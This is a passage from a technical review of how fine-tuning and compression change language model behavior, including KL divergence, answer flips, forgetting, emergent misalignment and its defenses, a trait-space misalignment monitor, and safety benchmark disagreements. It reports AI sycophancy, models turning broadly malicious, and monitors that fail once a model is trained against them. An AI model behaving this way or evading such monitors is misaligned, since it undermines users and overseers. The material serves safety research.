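Even a perfectly accurate reader can miss a change if the evidence is spread over several answers. *ELEPHANT* tests for what it calls moral sycophancy, where a model is given both sides of the same conflict separately and tells each person that they did nothing wrong. Either answer may look reasonable by itself. As *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes, the inconsistency appears only when one compares the two.

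Comparing label frequencies can miss a change in behavior. Suppose both sides of 100 conflicts ask a model whether they were in the wrong. The base model clears exactly one side in every conflict, while the fine-tuned model clears both sides in 50 conflicts and neither side in the other 50. Both models clear 100 of the 200 sides, so their label frequencies are identical.

| | Users cleared | Conflicts in which the model cleared both sides |
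|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100 of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| Fine-tuned model | 100 of 200 | 50 of 100 |

The share of users cleared is 50% for both models, so the drift magnitude is zero, even though the fine-tuned model contradicts itself in half of the conflicts. Labeling more single answers would not reveal this. One has to keep the answers in pairs and count the contradictory pairs. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which traces where sycophancy arises in training, counts such pairs and also counts cases where the model clears someone whom an online community had blamed. The paired count has the advantage of needing no outside verdict on who was right.

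Labels for single replies can also fail to separate kindness from sycophancy. Three of *ELEPHANT*'s scores measure whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's account of the situation. *FIGS* (2026) objects that these scores record whether a feature is present, so warmth counts toward sycophancy even when the advice is honest. It also tested cold replies written to score as low as possible on all three. These replies passed *ELEPHANT*'s test, but most failed a separate test for an appropriate amount of validation. A fine-tune that only made a model warmer could therefore look the same on *ELEPHANT*'s validation score as one that made it tell people what they want to hear.

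Over several turns, a model can also give an honest judgment and then weaken it when the user objects. The last reply may be polite and defensible, so a reader has to see the earlier one to know that the model gave way.

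## Change in task outcomes

Developers usually add up task outcomes, such as whether each answer was right, and report a score. If a fine-tuned model fails some items that the base model passed, and passes the same number that the base model failed, the score stays the same even though the model's behavior has changed.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in compressed models, not fine-tuned ones. Across six quantization methods and seven tests, accuracy mostly changed by 2 percentage points or less, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which the paper calls flips. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the count by 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

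Models are less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so gains can offset many of the losses even though a wrong answer has only one right option to change to and a right answer has three wrong ones. When Llama-2-70B-chat was right on MMLU, its first choice led its second by 0.76 in probability on average, compared with 0.43 when it was wrong. One form of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. For a model that gets 65 of 100 questions right, those rates mean that 3.3 right answers become wrong and 4.6 wrong answers change. If half of those 4.6 become right, the score falls by only one point, although 5.6 answers have switched between right and wrong.

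Flips can matter even when accuracy does not drop, because people mostly use chat models to write free text. Dutta and colleagues also tested the compressed models on 80 two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge. Models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals.

### Volume and direction

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, split flips into gains and losses. Let $V$ be the volume, the number of items that flipped, and let $f$ be the share of those flips that are improvements. The changed model then gains $fV$ items and loses $(1-f)V$. The difference is $V(2f-1)$, so on a test of $N$ items

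$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 items and ten items flip.

| Share of improvements, $f$ | Gains | Losses | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 64 |

If a model's score on 100 items drops by six points, at least six outcomes have flipped. But up to 60 outcomes can flip without changing a score of 70, if the model fails 30 items it used to pass and passes all 30 it used to fail.

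The formula is exact when every item is graded pass or fail and the score is the share of passes. Volume excludes rewritten answers that still pass.

### KL divergence and benchmark scores

Nikolić and colleagues used the formula to explain why KL divergence is a poor guide to which compressed model is best. They measured the per-token KL between the original Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and each of 28 quantized versions on Wikipedia text, and averaged each version's scores on tests of coding, instruction following, tool use and math. They did the same for 41 versions of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model, with a slightly different set of tests.

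| Rank correlation of KL with | Qwen, all 28 | Qwen, 17 nearest the original | Devstral, all 41 | Devstral, 16 nearest the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| Volume of flips | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Share of flips that are improvements | −0.70 | −0.14 | −0.86 | −0.41 |

KL rises with volume in every column. It is strongly related to direction only when the comparison includes badly damaged versions, because severe damage mostly turns passes into failures. Among versions close to the original, a larger KL means more flips but is only weakly related to whether they help.

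The correlation of 0.00 is uncertain. Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoff for "near" so that the correlation below it was not significant, which partly accounts for the result. With 17 models, the result is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. They repeated the analysis on all versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score and found correlations of −0.07 for Qwen and −0.23 for Devstral. This avoids choosing the cutoff by significance, but selecting models with similar scores weakens any correlation with the score. The relation seems to be much weaker near the original, though it may not be absent. They also tried 14 variants of the measure, including longer contexts and KL on responses alone, and none restored the correlation.

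They also checked individual coding problems. KL was on average only 8% to 22% higher on the problems a version failed than on those it passed. They then paired one version with each of five others and looked at the problems that only one of the two had solved. The version with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Their explanation is that many different programs solve the same problem, so a program can depart from the original model's tokens without being wrong. They expect such departures to do more harm in math, where one bad step can spoil everything after it. However, among versions near the original, KL was significantly related to the score on only one of Qwen's three math tests.

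### KL divergence and changed token choices

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026), a "flip" is a change in the model's most probable next token at one position in a text, rather than a change in the outcome of a whole task. The study covers 802 compressed or deliberately perturbed copies of 19 models. Each copy was given the same text as its original, so the results do not show how changed choices accumulate when a model writes freely.

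The best guide to the flip rate was total variation, which at each position is half the sum of the absolute changes in token probabilities:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\left|p(v) - q(v)\right|$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the two models' probabilities for token $v$. Total variation, averaged over positions, was close to the flip rate. The median ratio of flip rate to average total variation was 1.05, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means that about 4% of the top choices changed.

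The number of flips grows roughly as the square root of KL, because a small disturbance of size $\epsilon$ in the token scores changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to $\epsilon$, while KL grows as $\epsilon^2$. The factor in front of the root differs up to fourfold between models and texts, mainly because the square root is taken after KL is averaged over tokens. Suppose one text has a KL of 0.01 at every token, and another has 0.1 at one token in ten and zero elsewhere. Both have an average KL of 0.01, but the average of the square roots is 0.1 for the first and 0.032 for the second, so we would expect about three times as many flips in the first. Math solutions resemble the second text, since most of their tokens are nearly certain.

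KL figures from different reports can rank copies incorrectly by flip rate. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with more flips had the lower divergence. Among pairs that differed in both model and text, this happened in 10.8% for KL and 1.3% for total variation. For copies of one model on one text, it happened in only 0.2% of pairs for KL, so KL works well for ranking those copies by flip rate.

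Neither KL nor flip rate shows whether accuracy rose or fell. Felicio compared two copies of Gemma-3-4B made by different pruning methods, which set some weights to zero. On a set of school math problems, both had a KL of 0.10 nats and their flip rates were nearly equal, but one copy lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

### From compression to fine-tuning

The volume formula is arithmetic, so it also holds for a base model and its fine-tune. The correlations may not, because compression disturbs a model without aiming to improve any task, whereas developers fine-tune to get more gains than losses on some task. A KL that would indicate damage in a compressed model may come from a successful fine-tune.

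The ratio of 1.05 may not hold either. Felicio attributes it to compression shifting token scores much as random noise would, and warns that fine-tuning needs its own test. The ratio would fail, for example, if a fine-tune doubled every token score before the conversion to probabilities. A 60/40 choice between two tokens would become 69/31, a total variation of 0.09 at that position, but the top choice would stay the same at every position.

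The closest thing to fine-tuning in Felicio's study is quantization-aware training, which trains a model further so that rounding affects it less. In the one model family tested, it reduced KL to 29% to 57% of what ordinary quantization produced, and flips to 55% to 77%, close to the 54% to 75% that the square-root rule predicts. The rule therefore held after some training, though that training was meant to preserve the model's behavior.

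*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compares Qwen3-4B-Instruct models trained with GRPO and with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves toward the ones that score well. On single tasks the two methods reached similar accuracy, for example 74.5% and 75.1% on arithmetic puzzles. But training on four tasks in turn had different side effects under the two methods. The math stage moved the evolution-strategies model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats, and the GRPO model's by only 0.01. Over the whole sequence, answers on the other tasks moved on average 53% as much as answers on the trained task for evolution strategies and 23% as much for GRPO, though these figures varied widely over three runs.

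| | Base model | After GRPO | After evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | 77.5 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| Instruction following (%) | 79.7 | 78.4 | 81.9 |

The method that tended to cause more drift outside the trained task did worse on general knowledge but better on following instructions, so ranking the methods by drift would have predicted only one of these results.

### Whether KL predicts forgetting

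Forgetting is a fall in scores on tasks that the base model could already do. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence from the base model to the fine-tuned model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicts forgetting. This would be useful because nobody can test every old ability.

In one study, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on math, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and reinforcement learning, and tested on six unrelated benchmarks. The versions trained with reinforcement learning kept almost all their old abilities, while the SFT versions lost more as they improved on the new task. KL divergence from the original model was also smaller after reinforcement learning, even without a KL penalty. A curve that predicts forgetting from KL alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

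The fit was better in a toy experiment, where the curve explained 96%. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained a small network to recognize both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Many models can do this task perfectly. Suppose the base model, shown a 4, answers "4" with probability 0.5, "8" with probability 0.1, and odd digits otherwise. The KL from tuned to base model is 0.69 nats for a network that always answers "4" and 2.30 for one that always answers "8". It is lowest, at 0.51, for a network that answers only "4" or "8", in the base model's ratio of five to one.

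When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT with labels chosen to minimize KL, the model forgot even less than after reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning. These results come from interventions rather than correlations, and they make a good case that the answers a model learns matter more than the training algorithm.

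The link between KL on the new task and forgetting of old tasks has been observed but is not guaranteed. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in outcomes only on the prompts used to measure KL, which here come from the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit in language models to noise in their estimates, but a second cause of forgetting would also loosen the fit.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relation. It also reports that reinforcement learning causes less drift and less forgetting than SFT, but the correlation between drift, measured by KL, and forgetting was only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. In a straight-line fit, KL would explain 27% of the variation in forgetting. The study estimated KL from just 100 examples, so noise may again account for part of the gap.

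*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) trained chat models on new documents, either invented news stories or biomedical texts. It then correlated KL on the training data with the loss on tests of instruction following and math.

| | News, instructions | News, math | Biomedical, instructions | Biomedical, math |
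|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.22 | +0.54 | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.51 | +0.50 | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the eight correlations are negative, meaning that more drift went with less forgetting. But each correlation is based on only six fine-tuned models, as Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none comes close. The biomedical texts also generally caused less forgetting, which left less forgetting for KL to predict. These results cast some doubt on the rule but don't refute it.

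The same experiments suggest that it matters where the model moves. The abilities that declined most were those the developer's own chat training had added.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Pretrained model | Chat model | Chat model after training on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (%) | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Math (%) | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Code (%) | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |

Across seven tests, the gain from chat training correlated with the later loss at 0.83 for this model and between 0.56 and 0.98 for three others. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves a model back toward its pretrained version. The correlations are somewhat inflated because both the gain and the loss are calculated from the chat model's score, so a lucky score would raise both. But drops of 9 to 25 points are too large to be mostly due to luck.

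### Reducing KL on purpose

If drift causes forgetting, penalizing drift should prevent it. *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing plain SFT with SFT plus a KL penalty on two small models trained to repair software. The scores are the number of problems solved, with three attempts at each.

| | Qwen3.5-4B: base | SFT | SFT + penalty | Qwen3-4B-Thinking: base | SFT | SFT + penalty |
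|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL from the base model (nats per token) | 0 | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.111 |
| Software repair, the trained task (of 89) | 54 | 59 | 57 | 18 | 31 | 16 |
| Science questions (of 198) | 151 | 133 | 130 | 131 | 127 | 133 |
| Tool use (of 200) | 111 | 100 | 105 | 102 | 48 | 83 |
| Coding (of 120) | 60 | 48 | 44 | 92 | 82 | 87 |

For Qwen3.5-4B, the penalty cut KL by 41% but did not improve retention overall. The model solved 322 problems on the three untrained tests before fine-tuning, 281 after plain SFT and 279 after SFT with the penalty. Li and colleagues conclude that such a penalty does not reliably protect old abilities. For their second model, however, the corresponding totals were 325, 257 and 303, so the penalty prevented about two thirds of the loss, but the model no longer learned the new task, software repair. Li and colleagues report an average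 over all four tests, which hides this difference because the loss on software repair offsets the better retention.

They also compared two versions of Qwen3.5-4B with similar, very small drift. Their method varies the training strength from one step of a task to the next, while the control kept it constant. KL was 0.0080 for their method and 0.0057 for the control.

| | Their method | Same strength throughout |
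|---|---|---|
| Software repair (of 89) | 59 | 50 |
| Science questions (of 198) | 150 | 140 |
| Tool use (of 200) | 111 | 114 |
| Coding (of 120) | 61 | 72 |

The control was worse at science and better at coding, as we would expect if KL does not determine direction. But the larger gaps are each only about 1.1 to 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two sets of results as independent samples. Li and colleagues also had few training runs, and they say they cannot tell from their measurements whether drift causes forgetting.

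The studies disagree less than they seem to. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models over a wide range of drift, from cautious reinforcement learning to aggressive SFT, where KL separates mild from severe forgetting. The later experiments mostly compared variants of SFT, where the differences in KL were often smaller and the kind of change mattered more. Similarly, KL was informative over the full range of compressed models but nearly useless among the versions close to the original. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has yet varied the size and the direction of drift separately in a large set of fine-tuned models.

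### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

A 2023 dispute about GPT-4 showed how much a measured change can depend on the choice of test items and on formatting. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's model. Outsiders did not know what OpenAI had changed between them, so the paper compared two releases rather than testing a controlled fine-tune.

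In the most quoted result, reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June. But every number in that test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. For *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, the behavior had changed but both versions were equally bad at the task.

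Chen and colleagues then revised their study to use 500 primes and 500 composites.

| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only, first version of the study (%) | 97.6 | 2.4 |
| Half primes, half composites, revised version (%) | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Code that passed its tests as written (%) | 52 | 10 |
| Code that passed after removal of non-code text (%) | 52 | 70 |

On the balanced test, the drop shrank from 95 points to 33. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, which supports the critics' account of June. The March score of 84% is harder to reconcile with a model that always guesses "prime", since that would score 50%. But a model could reach 84% without testing for primes. Chen and colleagues drew the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5. A model that answered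 "composite" when the last digit was even or 5, and "prime" otherwise, would also score about 84%.

There is some evidence that the March version did more than that. It wrote out its reasoning when asked, and when Chen and colleagues read eight of its solutions, they found the logic mostly sound and seven conclusions correct. The June version usually gave no step-by-step reasoning even when asked, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. This is a large change in behavior, but a model that leaves out the reasoning may still be able to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in a later talk, saying that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same ability out of the model.

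The code result reversed when Chen and colleagues removed formatting marks from the output. GPT-4 had begun to put these marks around its programs in June, and the automatic judge rejected the programs as invalid code. Without the marks, the June version passed on 35 of 50 problems, up from 26 in March. Chen and colleagues still count the marks as a failure, because the prompt had asked for code only. Both conclusions are reasonable, since the June version was better at solving the problems but worse for anyone whose software ran its output directly.

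Formatting could also make the newer version look better. In a test where GPT-4 answered questions through a search program, exact matches rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer, but the program could not read it because the reply was in the wrong format.

The study also includes cases in which the total stayed stable while individual answers changed. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell by 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. By the volume formula, at most 8.2% of the questions went from right to wrong and at most 4.0% from wrong to right, with fewer of each if some wrong answers changed to other wrong ones. GPT-3.5 answered nearly every question of an opinion survey in both months, yet 27% of its answers differed. Chen and colleagues also measured the noise floor here by asking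 the same version twice, which changed 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June.

Answer formatting still distorts scores. When asked for only a letter on MMLU, Qwen3.6 began to explain its reasoning, even in its uncompressed original form, and the scoring program often found no answer. Nikolić and colleagues therefore left MMLU out of their average for this model. Across all 28 compressed versions, MMLU score correlated positively with KL divergence from the original (0.39).

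## Which measures catch a change in values

To test whether a measure detects changes in values, we need fine-tunes that we know changed a model's values, such as those that cause emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reproduced the effect with other synthetic training data, with reinforcement learning, and in models without safety training. It also used sparse autoencoders to look for internal features behind the effect and found that a "toxic persona" feature controls it most strongly. Because the training data is narrow and the change is broad, a measure can't pass this test just by recognizing the topic of the training data.

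The effect is fragile, however. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that response length in the training data largely explained why a few aligned examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately. When the researchers evened out the lengths while preserving the content, they could again misalign and realign models repeatedly.

### Penalties as a test

If a distance captures values, keeping it small during training should preserve them. Researchers can test this by adding the distance $D$ to the training loss:

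$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D(\pi_{\text{tuned}}, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

They then check whether the model still becomes misaligned. Because they control the distance directly, this is better evidence than a correlation between distance and misalignment. But almost any distance can pass if $\lambda$ is so large that the model hardly changes, so the model must also remain able to learn things unrelated to values. If the model does become misaligned, that is evidence against the distance only if the penalty kept it small.

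*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) used a KL penalty to make a model harmful in only one domain. In preliminary results, a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The researchers then penalized KL divergence from the original chat model on advice in other domains, such as finance. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

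The penalty covered advice in domains other than medicine. It also protected answers to general questions, which were not in the penalty data, but it did not protect medical advice.

The narrow misalignment also became general when the team removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. With a weaker penalty, some models learned the general misalignment too weakly for it to show, and they gave misaligned answers only after the team scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* attributes the models' tendency to learn the general solution to its lower training loss and greater robustness to disturbances.

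In a separate comparison of seven methods on Qwen3-8B trained on harmful medical advice, a KL penalty on about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers also gave a better trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned elsewhere than more elaborate methods did. One of those methods penalized changes in the model's internal states on the same examples. Adding the examples to the training data didn't prevent the misalignment, probably because training on an example rewards only the one answer it contains, whereas a KL penalty compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

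### KL divergence against feature distance

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared a defense that uses KL with one that uses a distance between internal states and several that use no distance. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. GPT-4o-mini then judged the models' answers to eight open-ended questions, each in three formats. They applied the KL penalty to the harmful training data itself, not to data from other domains.

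The feature-distance penalty, called LDIFS, is the squared distance between the two models' internal states at every fifth layer. Another defense adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal states during training, so that the weights have less need to learn it. A third puts an instruction to be evil in the system prompt during training. The last mixes in 5% ordinary instruction data, chosen because misaligned models predict it much worse than aligned ones do. These are averages over the four training datasets:

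| Defense | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Harmful answers in the trained domain (%) | Incoherent answers to general questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Evil direction | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Evil system prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Selected instruction data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

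The KL penalty cut general misalignment by more than 90%, although it covered only the narrow training data. Before fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of the general questions, and fine-tuning on legal advice without a defense raised that to 25.3%. By the data-processing inequality, such a rise requires a KL divergence of at least 1.2 nats per answer on the general questions. A penalty on legal questions does not directly limit that divergence, so no inequality guarantees the reduction.

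The preliminary results on medical advice suggest an explanation. Even on medical questions, the generally misaligned model had about twice the KL divergence of the narrowly misaligned one. A KL penalty on those questions alone would therefore penalize general misalignment more than narrow misalignment. This has not been confirmed in the models that Kaczér and colleagues trained.

The KL penalty also roughly halved harmful answers in the trained domain. This may be a drawback for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, because the model learns the customer's task less well. But a shift toward giving bad legal advice is itself relevant to the model's values, so a measure of values should detect it. Harmless tasks are a better test of whether KL penalizes too much.

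| Defense | Arithmetic with redefined symbols (%) | Questions in Faroese (%) | School math, by reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| None | 34.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 0.3 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 34.0 | 39.5 | – |
| Evil direction | 35.3 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Evil system prompt | 35.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Selected instruction data | 35.7 | 40.3 | – |

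In the arithmetic task, the usual symbols for operations such as addition and division exchange meanings. The model did not learn the new meanings at all with the KL penalty. Changing the meaning of the plus sign counts as a large change under KL, even though it has nothing to do with values. The penalty did no harm in Faroese, perhaps because the answers there are extracts from a passage and the base model already gave them a reasonable probability. In this experiment, KL preserved values well but was not specific to them.

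Training with the feature-distance penalty gave nearly the same results as training without a defense, and Kaczér and colleagues found that varying the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1 made little difference. These results could mean that the distance between internal states has little to do with values, but they more likely mean that the penalty was too weak to keep the distance small. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against feature distance as a measure.

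Most of these figures come from single training runs, but the KL penalty had a similar effect on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. It cut general misalignment from 30.3% to 2.8% and harmful answers in the trained domain from 44.4% to 18.7%.

### Penalizing twenty features

A distance may work better if it covers only the part of a model's internal state that affects values. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on incorrect financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 0% to 40%. They then used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that had changed and could also control the behavior. Steering such a feature in one direction made the base model misaligned, and steering it in the other made the misaligned model behave better.

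They selected twenty of these features and repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on any movement in the harmful direction. A moderate penalty reduced misalignment to 21%. A penalty a hundred times stronger reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Averaged over six kinds of harmful training data, an intermediate penalty cut misalignment by 93% and reduced learning of the trained task by only about 4%. For the same amount of learning, the method prevented more misalignment than a KL penalty did.

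The choice of features mattered, since penalizing random features or those that had changed most gave partial protection at best. The largest internal changes evidently did not always affect values, which is a problem for any distance measure that adds up all changes.

Over several rounds of training on the same data, misalignment gradually returned even under a strong penalty. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the fine-tuned model's internal states at the penalized layer with the base model's during writing, the misalignment disappeared. The harmful signal must therefore still have been passing through that layer, probably in directions that the twenty features did not cover. A measure that detects a change in values can thus stop working once a model has been trained against it, which is a reason not to use the same features both as the penalty and as the check on whether it worked.

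### Trait-space monitoring

Researchers can also test how well a distance predicts misalignment during training, instead of penalizing it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses seven directions in a model's internal states, which represent honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

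To find the direction for a trait, they give the base model five system prompts that express the trait and five that contradict it, each with the same 30 questions. The direction $\mathbf{d}_t$ is the difference between the two average internal states, scaled to length 1. At each checkpoint during fine-tuning, they run 115 neutral prompts, average the internal states and compute

$$\Delta s_t = (\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{tuned}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{base}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_t$$

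This gives seven numbers, one per trait. A regression model uses them to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor flags the checkpoint if the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

Nghiem and colleagues fitted the monitor on four fine-tuning datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs. By GPT-4o's judgments, 217 of them exceeded the paper's 6% threshold for "dangerous." AUROC is the probability that the monitor predicts a higher rate for a random dangerous checkpoint than for a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

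| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed (%) | Safe checkpoints flagged (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, linear regression | 16.6 | 21.1 | 0.936 |
| Seven main directions of change, linear regression | 18.0 | 2.0 | 0.957 |
| "Evil" direction only | 3.7 | 25.5 | 0.939 |
| Total distance between internal states | 24.0 | 2.0 | 0.959 |
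| Size of the weight change, by layer | 17.1 | 10.8 | 0.937 |
| Size of the weight change, one number | 50.2 | 16.7 | 0.760 |
| Training loss | 47.0 | 15.9 | 0.763 |

The best version of the monitor missed only four dangerous checkpoints. The same kind of regression did far worse with seven style directions, including verbosity, formality and warmth. It missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, not much better than the 43.9% it missed with random directions. Style and values are therefore at least partly separate inside these models, even though ordinary embedding distances mix them.

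The advantage of the seven traits depends on the type of regression, though. With linear regression, the traits did worse than seven directions taken from the data without reference to values. The total distance between internal states also ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.959. In these datasets, dangerous training usually moved a model further than harmless training did, so distance could predict misalignment without measuring values.

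To test whether the monitor registers more than the size of a change, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same prompts. In Llama, the harmless training moved the seven traits 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. In Qwen, the figures were 65% and 39%. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. These results are better evidence than the AUROC that the monitor registers more than size.

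The monitor has several limits:

- It needs the model's internal states, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.
- It needs examples of dangerous training. Without the three harmful-advice datasets, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints, and without the extreme-sports data as well, it missed 68%.
- It may not transfer to another model. On Qwen 14B, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint until the team refitted it with that model's own data, after which it missed 16.4%.
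- It missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when the team trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on.
- It did not work reliably on models that were already misaligned before the fine-tuning began.

It also gives little advance warning. It flagged four of 24 dangerous runs before the judged rate crossed 6%, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four afterward. It is mainly useful for deciding, with little compute, which checkpoints need a full evaluation. Nghiem and colleagues did not test it on reinforcement learning, backdoors, or models that behave differently when they recognize a test.

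None of these experiments compares all four measurement spaces on the same fine-tuned models. Nghiem and colleagues come closest, but they left out KL divergence and the distance between embedded responses. Their extreme-sports models would suit such a comparison, because the models in each pair were trained on the same prompts and differed only in whether the training answers were dangerous.

### When safety benchmarks disagree

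Judged measures target values directly, but they can give opposite results on whether a model became safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and tested it on several lists of harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers ended well below the base model's on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 requests in 44 categories, but above it on BeaverTails-Intent, which has 500 requests that GPT-4o had classified as clearly harmful.

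Llama Guard judged both sets of answers, so the conflict can't come from using different judges, although a guard's errors can vary with the type of request. The model may have become safer on some types of request and less safe on others. Whether it became safer overall would then depend on how much weight each type gets.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, found a similar problem with refusals. Their library, SafeTune, averages refusal rates over seven benchmarks. After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on medical data, it refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. A developer who ran only HarmBench could conclude that the model still refused most harmful requests. The average fell from 80.3% to 56.5%, which is far from the result on either benchmark.

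The average is still useful for finding large changes. It fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and training data that Seth and colleagues tested. Training on code lowered it by 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B but by 64.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B, so the topic of the training data poorly predicts how much a model's refusals will change.

General benchmarks can also miss the change that matters most for a particular use. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions and tested it with prompts designed to make it discriminate. They then tried to repair it, first by changing its weights and then by also steering its internal states.

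| | Refuses general harmful requests (%) | Refuses unfair lending requests (%) | Cites traits such as sex or religion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.5 | 8.3 | 66.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5 | 0.0 | 95.8 |
| After repair of the weights | 93.5 | 4.2 | 91.7 |
| After repair and steering | 97.5 | 8.3 | 83.3 |

The fully repaired model was safer than the original as measured by its general refusal rate, but it cited protected traits to justify lending decisions more often. The lending percentages are consistent with a set of only 24 prompts. If so, the fall in lending refusals from 8.3% to zero is a difference of two answers, and the rise in biased justifications, from 16 answers to 23, is better evidence of a change.

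### Profiles of behavior

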